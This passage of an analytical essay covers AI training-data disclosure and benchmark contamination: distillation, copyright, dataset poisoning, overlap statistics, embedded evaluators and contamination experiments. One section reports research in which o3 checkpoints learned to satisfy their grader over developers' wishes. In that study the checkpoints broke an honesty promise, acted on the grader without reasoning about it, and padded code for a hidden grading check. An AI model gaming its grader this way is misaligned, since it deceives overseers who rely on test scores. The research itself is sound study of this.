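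The copying argument is much stronger against releasing a sample of post-training tasks, which benchmark builders would want so they can judge whether a model has practised a particular format. A rival could learn from a few hundred well-chosen tasks what the developer is trying to teach and how it rewards success. Developers therefore have a fair case for refusing to publish such a sample, though they might still show it to a vetted assessor under a confidentiality agreement.

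### Distillation and hidden reasoning text

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its training data. In distillation, the competitor sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model on them. Toner notes that developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a rival's model against the rival's terms of service.

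Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to Congress the same month, accusing it of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work.

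Reasoning text is especially useful for distillation because it includes the steps that lead to the answer. A weaker model learns little from training on only the answer to the baker question, 18, but if it also trains on the steps (six remaining trays of 18 rolls make 108 rolls, which fill 18 bags of six), it may learn a method that works on other problems.

OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' chains of thought from users since *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first of these models, o1. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by Willison, quotes the company's reasons, which include user experience, competitive advantage, the option of monitoring the reasoning, and not wanting to show users reasoning that might break its policies. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on the text. As someone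 who builds software on these models, he was unhappy with the decision.

Hiding the text does not fully solve the problem. Anthropic describes prompts in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. So developers also look for suspicious patterns of use. OpenAI has systems to detect customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*.

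Anthropic also presents distillation as a safety problem, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons. This would connect the copying argument to the misuse argument, but the connection depends on how much ability distillation transfers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks nobody knows how much that is. He describes the practice as common in the industry and quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models. He also points out that DeepSeek is among China's strongest developers, although Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to it than to the other two. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own model.

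Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* (2026) summarises a White House memo of April 2026, in which officials said that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals but perform comparably on select benchmarks. If so, a distilled model's scores on those benchmarks exaggerate how close it is to the original. The weaker model might also pick up benchmark answers that the stronger one had memorised. Benchmark builders would therefore want to know whether a model was distilled and from what, but the company that distilled it has strong reason to conceal this fact about its training data.

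Distillation justifies a company in withholding its model's reasoning text and restricting suspicious accounts, but not in hiding the training data. Copiers train on the model's answers, and publishing how much the training data overlaps with a benchmark would not give them any more answers.

The precautions make outside testing harder. A tester who could read a model's full reasoning might notice it recalling an answer before doing any of the work. Token probabilities can also give clues about whether a model has seen a question. But Sokhansanj identifies both as information that, unlike ordinary answers, might support a trade-secret claim if distillers obtained it. A developer that gave this information to every customer would also be giving it to its competitors.

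### Copyright suits and personal information

A published list of training data can be evidence in a lawsuit. In July 2023 the writers Sarah Silverman, Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta for training on their books. Their complaint relied on Meta's report on the first Llama model, which named a collection called Books3 as one of its sources. The suit may be one reason Meta's later reports are vaguer about training data.

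The New York Times and the New York Daily News were suing OpenAI over their articles when the company asked the US government to protect AI companies' ability to learn from copyrighted material. TheWrap's *OpenAI Argues US Will Forfeit AI Lead to China* also reports that other publishers, such as News Corp and Vox Media, had signed content deals. A complete list of training data would show every publisher whether a developer had used its work. Publishers without a deal could sue or ask for payment, and those with one could compare themselves with their competitors.

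The risk of being sued is a good reason for a developer to want secrecy, but not for anyone else to accept it. If the training was lawful, publishing a list of the training data mainly exposes the developer to the cost of proving it, and if it was unlawful, the writers have a right to know. Secrecy may not last anyway, because a court can order a company to show its data to the other side. Companies also have a reason not to make this argument openly, since it suggests that they expect to be sued.

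It still affects benchmark builders, because they need a list of sources to avoid derivative contamination. A developer could reduce the legal risk by naming only broad categories, but the builder of the gene benchmark could not tell from "medical journals" which archive to avoid.

Privacy is a better argument for keeping the full dataset closed, because publication could harm people who had no say. Web text contains names, addresses and accounts of people's illnesses. Some developers also train on conversations with their users. Someone who posted about an illness may have since deleted the post, and a developer that released its dataset would be publishing it again in a form anyone could search. Removing personal details first would help, but automatic filters miss some of them, and copies of a released dataset are no easier to recall than released weights.

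Even a service that only answers yes or no to whether a text appears in the training data could leak private facts. For example, somebody could type in a sentence about a neighbour's diagnosis. A developer can prevent this by accepting only items from published benchmarks as queries. The percentage of a benchmark's items that appear in the data reveals nothing about any individual, unless the benchmark itself consists of personal records.

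### Gaming and poisoning

Detailed disclosure might also help people interfere with training. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can use knowledge of a defence to get around it. They cite Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write and detect fake news. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's own articles, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Similarly, if a developer publishes its exact rule for rejecting spam or malicious text from its training data, an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it passes.

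A data list helps an attacker choose where to put the text. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which users download the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses were on expired domains. Anyone who bought one of these domains could replace the pictures, and everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would train on the replacements. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets. That may be enough for an attacker who wants a model to misbehave only on a particular subject.

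Publishing the files instead of the addresses would have prevented this attack on the datasets. A list that a developer publishes after training cannot help anyone poison the model already trained, but it could help them poison the next one if the developer returns to the same websites. An overlap statistic contains no addresses, so it would not help an attacker do this.

Gaming is a slightly harder problem for overlap reporting, because Zhang and colleagues also ask developers to explain how they measured the overlap. Suppose a developer discloses that it counts a question as a match only if 13 consecutive words agree. A vendor of practice problems could reword benchmark questions just enough to get past the check, and its product would then raise the developer's scores without raising the reported overlap. The developer could describe the method in general terms and withhold the threshold,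 but that would make the figure harder to interpret. It would do better to add a second check that compares meaning, which the vendor cannot defeat by changing a few words.

### What an overlap statistic could still reveal

An overlap statistic can reveal something about the training data. If every passage in a reading benchmark comes from one newspaper's archive and a developer reports 80% overlap, the newspaper can infer that the developer probably trained on much of that archive. The risk is small for benchmarks that draw on many sources. Developers would also still choose which benchmarks to report, so a newspaper could not build a benchmark from its own articles and demand its overlap figure.

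Exact figures can also reveal whether a particular question was in the training data. Suppose a developer finds 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions in its data. The benchmark's owner then adds one question, and the developer searches the same data again and reports 301 matches out of 1,001. Anyone who compares the two reports can tell that the new question was in the data. If the developer rounds to the nearest whole per cent, it reports 30% both times, and the comparison no longer reveals this. Rounding changes the reported overlap by at most half a percentage point, which barely affects how readers should interpret a score.

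The remaining drawback of disclosure, and perhaps the one that matters most to companies, is the embarrassment of a high figure. Companies have a real commercial interest in avoiding that embarrassment, but only because they want customers to believe a number they might doubt if they knew more.

Some developers have published their entire datasets, with trillions of tokens, and carried on working. But none of them is a company that depends on selling access to a leading model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops OLMo, is a non-profit research institute, and public money paid for the Swiss and German open-data models. Their experience is therefore little evidence of what such a company would lose by publishing its data.

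Bostrom's economics suggests which companies could afford to publish their training methods. A firm can profit from an idea it gives away if it also sells something that the idea makes more valuable. Nvidia, for example, has published much of the data behind its Nemotron models, and it sells the chips that other people use to train theirs. According to Semafor, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that the company was building chips and data centres as its defence against competitors. If the advantage shifts towards hardware, secret training recipes may matter less, but OpenAI has not started publishing its recipes as a result.

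The evidence about overlap statistics is more direct. The five developers that passed Zhang and colleagues' survey by publishing an analysis are all companies with competitors, and none had to open its full training data to do so. But they chose what to report and how to measure it, so we can't tell from their experience how much it would hurt a company to publish a figure that cast doubt on one of its best scores.

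## The case for selective disclosure

Supporters of selective disclosure want developers to share specific facts with specific people under certain conditions, instead of publishing everything or nothing. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues set out the general idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which covers many kinds of sensitive information, including medical records. They use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people use information for an agreed purpose but not misuse it.

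### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict between using information and protecting it to three problems. The first is copying, because whoever receives a file can pass it on or use it for something else. The second is bundling, because a useful fact often comes with others. For example, a driving licence that proves its holder is old enough to buy alcohol also shows her name and address. The third is recursive oversight. Anyone who supervises the use of the data needs a supervisor too.

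A benchmark builder who asks about the baker question runs into all of these. She needs only one fact about trillions of words of training data. If the developer gave her the whole corpus, it could never get it back. If the developer let an assessor look instead, she would have to trust the assessor.

The paper divides a solution into five parts. Input privacy means people can get a result without seeing the data behind it, as when a developer searches its own corpus and publishes only an overlap percentage. Output privacy means nobody can work back from the result to the data, which is why rounding that percentage helps. Input verification is evidence that the right data went into the calculation, for instance that the developer searched everything the model trained on. Output verification is evidence that the calculation ran as described. Flow governance determines who can change these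 rules and whose agreement they need.

The overlap statistics that developers now publish protect privacy reasonably well but are hard to verify. Cryptography could partly solve this problem. The developer would publish a hash of its training data, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. It would then run the search for overlap in a secure enclave, a processor environment whose contents stay encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The enclave would sign the result together with the hash, so a reader could confirm which program had run on which files. The same tools can hide test questions from the developer, as in double-blind evaluation. But a hash doesn't prove that the developer included every file, so somebody would still have to compare the files with the records of the training run.

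### How a developer computes an overlap statistic

The developer first cleans the text so that a comma or a capital letter can't hide a match. The cleaned baker question has 27 words, which the developer splits into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, called n-grams. If the length is eight words, the first sequence runs from "a" to "rolls" and the next from "baker" to "each", and there are 20 in all. A program then searches the training data for each one.

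Suppose the data contain an easier exercise from a teachers' website: "A baker fills seven trays with 18 rolls each. How many rolls does she have?" Two of the 20 sequences match, and together they cover the first nine of the question's 27 words, or 33%. The exercise doesn't reveal the answer, but a developer who sets the overlap threshold at 30% would flag the question, while one who sets it at 80% would count it as clean.

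The developer repeats this for every question, reports the flagged share as the overlap rate, and compares the model's accuracy on the flagged and clean questions. The choice of threshold can change the result a great deal. Take an invented benchmark of 100 questions, on which a model scores 72%:

| Share of the question's words found in the data | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full copies) | 10 | 9 |
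| 30% to 60% (partial copies) | 30 | 21 |
| Under 30% | 60 | 42 |

With the 80% threshold, the developer flags only the ten full copies and reports an overlap rate of 10%. The model gets 90% of the flagged questions right and 70% of the clean ones. With the 30% threshold, the developer also flags the partial copies, so the overlap rate rises to 40%. Accuracy falls to 75% on the flagged questions and stays at 70% on the clean ones. A reader who saw only the two overlap rates might think that one model had four times as much exposure as another, when both rates describe the same model.

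In this example, the developer would estimate the gain from exposure as the overall score minus the clean score, which is two points under either threshold because the partial copies gave the model no advantage. If they had helped it answer 27 of the 30 partially copied questions correctly, its overall score would have been 78%. The 30% threshold would still give a clean score of 70%, so the estimated gain would be eight points. The 80% threshold would count those 30 questions as clean, which would raise the clean score to about 77% and shrink the estimated gain to just over one point. A high threshold can therefore hide the effect of exposure as well as its extent.

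### The methods behind GPT-4 and Llama 3.1

OpenAI used a simple version of this procedure in its 2023 GPT-4 report. It removed spaces and symbols, took three random stretches of 50 characters from each test question, and flagged the question if any of the three appeared in the pre-training data. It then estimated a score from only the unflagged questions. This method could flag a long question because of one short match, and it could also miss partial copies. If a web page contained half of a long question, each stretch would have a roughly even chance of falling inside that half, so all three would miss it about one time in eight.

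The search generally left out the answers, so a page that posed a question without answering it still counted as a match. OpenAI also did not explicitly check the post-training data from human feedback, which it considered unlikely to contain any particular question because the dataset was so small. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it would be a poor one for a model whose developer buys thousands of practice problems from vendors.

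Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers Llama 3.1, is closer to the baker example. Meta measured the share of each question's tokens that belonged to an eight-token sequence found in the pre-training data. For each benchmark, it flagged questions above whichever threshold showed the largest significant gain from exposure. This makes an effect easier to find, but readers can't directly compare the rates for two benchmarks. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Meta flagged 52% of the items and found almost no gain. On HumanEval and the exam benchmark MMLU, the method flagged so many items that Meta could not estimate the gain well.

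Developers have not settled on a common method since then, and system cards still rarely included overlap rates by 2026. The separate checks in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview suit the individual benchmarks but make it harder to compare the model with other developers' models.

### Reworded questions and the need for trust

Very small changes to a question can defeat a search for matching word sequences. Suppose someone edits the baker question to read: "A baker fills seven trays with 18 buns each, drops one tray, and packs the leftover rolls in bags of six. How many packets does she fill?" Only three of the 27 words have changed, and the answer is still 18. But no run of unchanged words is longer than seven, so a search for eight-word sequences finds nothing. OpenAI's check for matching 50-character stretches would miss it too. These searches also miss translated questions, such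 as some of the GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S.

Matching shorter sequences would catch more edited copies, but it would also flag stock phrases. A developer that adds a search by meaning still has to set a threshold for how similar is too similar.

Readers have to trust the developer about most of these choices. They can't confirm that the search covered post-training, that it included a vendor's practice tasks, or that the developer chose its threshold before seeing the results. A developer that tried five thresholds could publish the lowest rate without lying.

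A developer could easily disclose more about contamination. It could report the rate at several thresholds and give separate figures for pre-training and post-training. It could also list the flagged questions by number, except for benchmarks on hacking or weapons. The benchmark's owner could then rescore every model on the clean questions. Rival developers would learn little about the training data, since the list would identify only questions that the owner wrote. These disclosures would not show whether the developer had searched all of its training data. Someone else would have to see the data to check that.

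### Assessors inside the company

Developers have begun to let outside assessors see some of what they won't publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early trial that the nonprofit ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unpublished reasoning text.

These arrangements exist to assess danger, but similar reasons apply to checking for benchmark overlap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Benchmarks run on a finished model have the same limitation.

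Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would have "employee-like access". The company wants to be accountable to the public but says it can't publish everything relevant, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. So it shows such material to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

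According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides which passages fall into them.

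This was a real improvement on METR's earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had been engaged before the announcement and saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of their review or block its publication, but did neither.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task and limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive "based on what each evaluation needs". The list includes model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, and training and evaluation data.

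Access differs widely among the four. Apollo will see training data relevant to whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine records of the model's attempts at tasks during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Goodfire will study model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception.

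The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected alignment tests, transcripts from training and testing |
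| Developer's control over the report | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor may disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

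OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a vendor's practice tasks included benchmark questions. To publish this, Apollo would have to find the questions in the data or get OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo would still be permitted to report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

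OpenAI is more specific about training data than Anthropic, but its assessors have narrower access overall. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

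An assessor with the access that OpenAI describes could help benchmark builders by rerunning the developer's overlap search, checking that the search covered post-training, and looking for reworded questions. It could also report which question formats a model had been trained on, while keeping the training tasks private. Neither company has announced an assessment of this kind.

### What checkpoints from one training run revealed

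*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Apollo and OpenAI, shows what an outsider can learn with access to more than a finished model. The researchers examined checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that trained its capabilities and included no safety training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The researchers wanted to know whether a model was learning to do what its developers intended or only what it expected the grader to reward.

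The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The team therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then took a coding test in which they could complete the task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

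The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't plausibly explain a change that large.

The study needed two copies of the model because the documents also had side effects. At the early checkpoint, the model broke its promise much less often after being given either set of documents than it had before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent by discussing it so much. Both copies were given documents about honesty, so comparing them with each other largely removes this effect.

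The team also ran 14 coding evaluations involving harmless preferences, such as a preference for one of two equivalent ways to write a loop. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any document they were trained on.

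A model that follows its grader may do well on a test and behave differently when nobody is grading. One checkpoint added irrelevant code to its answer because a hidden grading file checked for it. Such a model could score high on an alignment benchmark, and the score alone would not distinguish it from a model that behaves well for other reasons.

Reading the model's reasoning would have helped, but it would not have been enough. In tests designed to reveal this tendency, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, yet acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. In some transcripts, then, they must have acted to satisfy the grader without writing any reasoning about it.

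Outsiders could have run the part of the study that used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The team found that training this model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. But finding out when the tendency appeared during o3's training required checkpoints that only OpenAI had.

This was joint research, not an independent audit, although OpenAI let its researchers publish an unflattering result. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that customers used. The experiment also didn't measure train-test overlap, and an assessor could have repeated it without opening the training corpus, so benchmark builders would need a different kind of access.

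### Consent and independence

Advocates of fuller disclosure object that a company can withdraw the access it gives an outside assessor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, arguing that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

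Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, but METR's position is weaker because its powers come from an agreement with the company. A bank examiner's powers come from the law, and a bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the findings.

METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are the best reply to the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) told readers that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It reached this later view after seeing a private version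 of the report. We still can't tell from these cases what would happen if METR wanted to publish something that threatened a major product.

The right to report a refusal gives assessors some leverage. If Transluce asks to see a dataset and OpenAI says no, readers will find out. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the pilot, and Transluce can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. A law guaranteeing access would be stronger. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

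### What the public can check

Even an independent assessor may have to ask the public for trust. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

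*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this is a serious loss. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then learn which methods work, scientists outside the industry could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge whether the assessor was any good. She accepts that readers will have to trust assessors not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust every difficult judgement as well.

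Her argument is weaker against an assessor who checks overlap. Cotra complains that companies' claims about risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, and METR found that much of Anthropic's redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A claim that 12% of a benchmark's questions share at least 80% of their words with the training data is far more precise. An assessor could publish its search program and thresholds, and report a figure for each stage of training. Readers would have to trust that the assessor ran the program on the right files, but they could examine nearly everything else.

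Some judgements would still be difficult, especially those about reworded questions. The assessor could show readers how it made these judgements by applying the same rule to an open corpus, where anyone can look at the matches.

### Benchmark builders outside the arrangement

Most benchmark builders will never work inside an AI company. If an assessor learns that a developer used a particular archive of medical journals, that helps the builder of the gene benchmark only if the assessor is allowed to pass it on. The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors publish about risk, but they also let the companies redact confidential information, which could well include the names of data sources.

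Assessors also have limited time, and each is skilled in only some areas. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are examining, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. A specialist in deceptive models may not be the right person to judge whether two genetics questions are equivalent.

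A query service could avoid much of this. Builders would send their questions to an assessor, who would run one standard program against the training data and return a rate and the item numbers of the flagged questions. The program could compare hundreds of benchmarks with a corpus, which six people couldn't do by hand. Builders would get the membership access that Shen and colleagues describe without getting the data. This would also be more useful than a legally required summary of sources, which describes the data without testing any question against it.

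Builders would have to trust the assessor with any unpublished questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. It advises evaluators to hold back a large part of their test sets, because developers can use published questions to generate new training data. It also says impartial third parties are well suited to keeping those questions. The same organisation could hold a builder's secret questions and search a developer's secret corpus for them, so the builder and developer wouldn't have to show each other their material.

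### The risk of leaks

Defenders of secrecy object that every assessor is another person who might leak. They can cite two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

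Assessors who work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, don't need to take files away, so an attack on their own organisation's systems should expose less. Giving six more people access also adds little risk for a company that already trusts a large staff with its secrets. Data vendors may be a bigger danger, as the theft from Mercor suggests.

An assessor's memory is harder to control. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if a valuable training technique fits into a single sentence, as Toner warns, an assessor could carry it from one company to the other without taking a file. Separate teams for each developer would reduce this risk, and OpenAI has protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These precautions matter most for assessors who read training recipes or talk to engineers. An assessor who only checks benchmark overlap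 would have much less to leak, because they could work from a search program's output and the records of which files it covered.

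## How much exposure to test material changes scores

Asking an assessor to check for benchmark overlap makes sense only if overlap changes scores. If a model gains almost nothing from training on a test, readers can trust its score even when the developer keeps the training data secret. Researchers have measured the effect by deliberately adding test questions to training data, and their results range from no gain to nearly perfect scores.

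### Copies of the test in the training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and the text contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. The team trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

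Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as well as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the training text. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When the team changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, accuracy fell to about zero, the same as for the uncontaminated models.

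A few copies had an effect that didn't show up in accuracy. The team also measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct solution. After a single copy, almost all the models had a lower loss on MATH than the team estimates an uncontaminated model could reach with unlimited computing power. That estimate is shaky because it extends a curve from very small models to infinity, but the probabilities clearly changed well before accuracy did.

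Accuracy lags because the model has to write out a whole solution, and one wrong token can make the answer wrong. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised solution a probability of 99% and picks each token at random according to these probabilities. It will reproduce a 100-token solution about 37% of the time (0.99^100) and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time.

A model often predicts the later tokens of a memorised text more confidently than the earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss on token number *t* as roughly *E* + *A* × *t*^(−α), where *E* is the loss that never goes away and α is how fast the rest shrinks. If *E* is well above zero, the chance of reciting a whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If *E* is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the model can recite solutions of any length. This happened only when the training data contained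 many copies of the test.

Multiple-choice questions are easier to contaminate, because the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into training text and held out 10,000 others for comparison. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla" after the model that popularized it.

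| Parameters | Questions never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies added 16 points to the largest model's score, whereas ten copies of MATH had almost no effect in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. Bordt and colleagues think even a single copy could add up to three points to a 774-million-parameter model's score.

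A developer who trained directly on the tests could raise scores much more. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that selective exposure to public test sets can give GPT-2, a model from 2019, strong leaderboard scores without meaningful generalization.

### Forgetting during long training

Developers now train many models on much more data than the Chinchilla amount. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than ten times as much. Bordt and colleagues found that long training can erase the effect of contamination. When they spread 12 copies of each question through the training of their smallest model, the copies raised its score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

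They then put all the copies into an early part of training and continued with new text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of it, even 144 copies gave no advantage. When the team instead continued by repeating the same 100 million tokens, part of the advantage remained.

The team also tried this on a larger model, OLMo-7B. They trained a partly trained version on four copies of each of four benchmarks, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then continued training for 13% of the remaining training time. By then 87% of the gain had gone, leaving an advantage of about two points on two of the benchmarks and one too small to detect on the others.

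Nobody outside a large company can afford this experiment on a model like Llama 3 405B, so the team estimated forgetting from weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks them by one part in 100,000, less than 1% of an early update is left after 500,000 steps. In the team's small-scale experiments, models forgot test questions even faster than this calculation predicts. The calculation suggests that Llama 3 405B forgot the first 10% of its training data.

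This is only partly reassuring, since it doesn't establish what happened to the other 90%. It also applies only to test questions that are followed by much new text. Post-training comes last, so a model has little chance to forget a benchmark question that was among its practice tasks. This is another reason for developers to report overlap separately for pre-training and post-training, and it would help if they also reported the number of copies.

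### Reworded and similar questions

The small models that memorised MATH could not solve reworded problems, but larger models can often use what they learned from one version of a question to answer another. In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that training models of up to 13 billion parameters on rephrased test questions raised their scores on the originals. They also showed that standard filters missed the rephrased versions.

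*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for such material in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. It counted a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. By this definition, the problem about the florist's roses is a semantic duplicate of the baker question.

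A search of all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data found at least one semantic duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and almost none of the MBPP ones. Some of this overlap is unavoidable. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and it's hard to imagine a large collection of code without one.

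Researchers split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 7B on exact or reworded copies of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories, the model scored 66% before this training. After training on exact copies of half the questions, it scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the half it had not seen. Training on reworded copies raised scores by about as much.

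The overlap statistics that developers publish would underestimate this gain. Subtracting the clean score from the overall score gives a gain of 0.3 points (87.6% minus 87.3%), when the real gain was over 21. The method assumes that seeing one question doesn't help with the others, which was false on MuSR.

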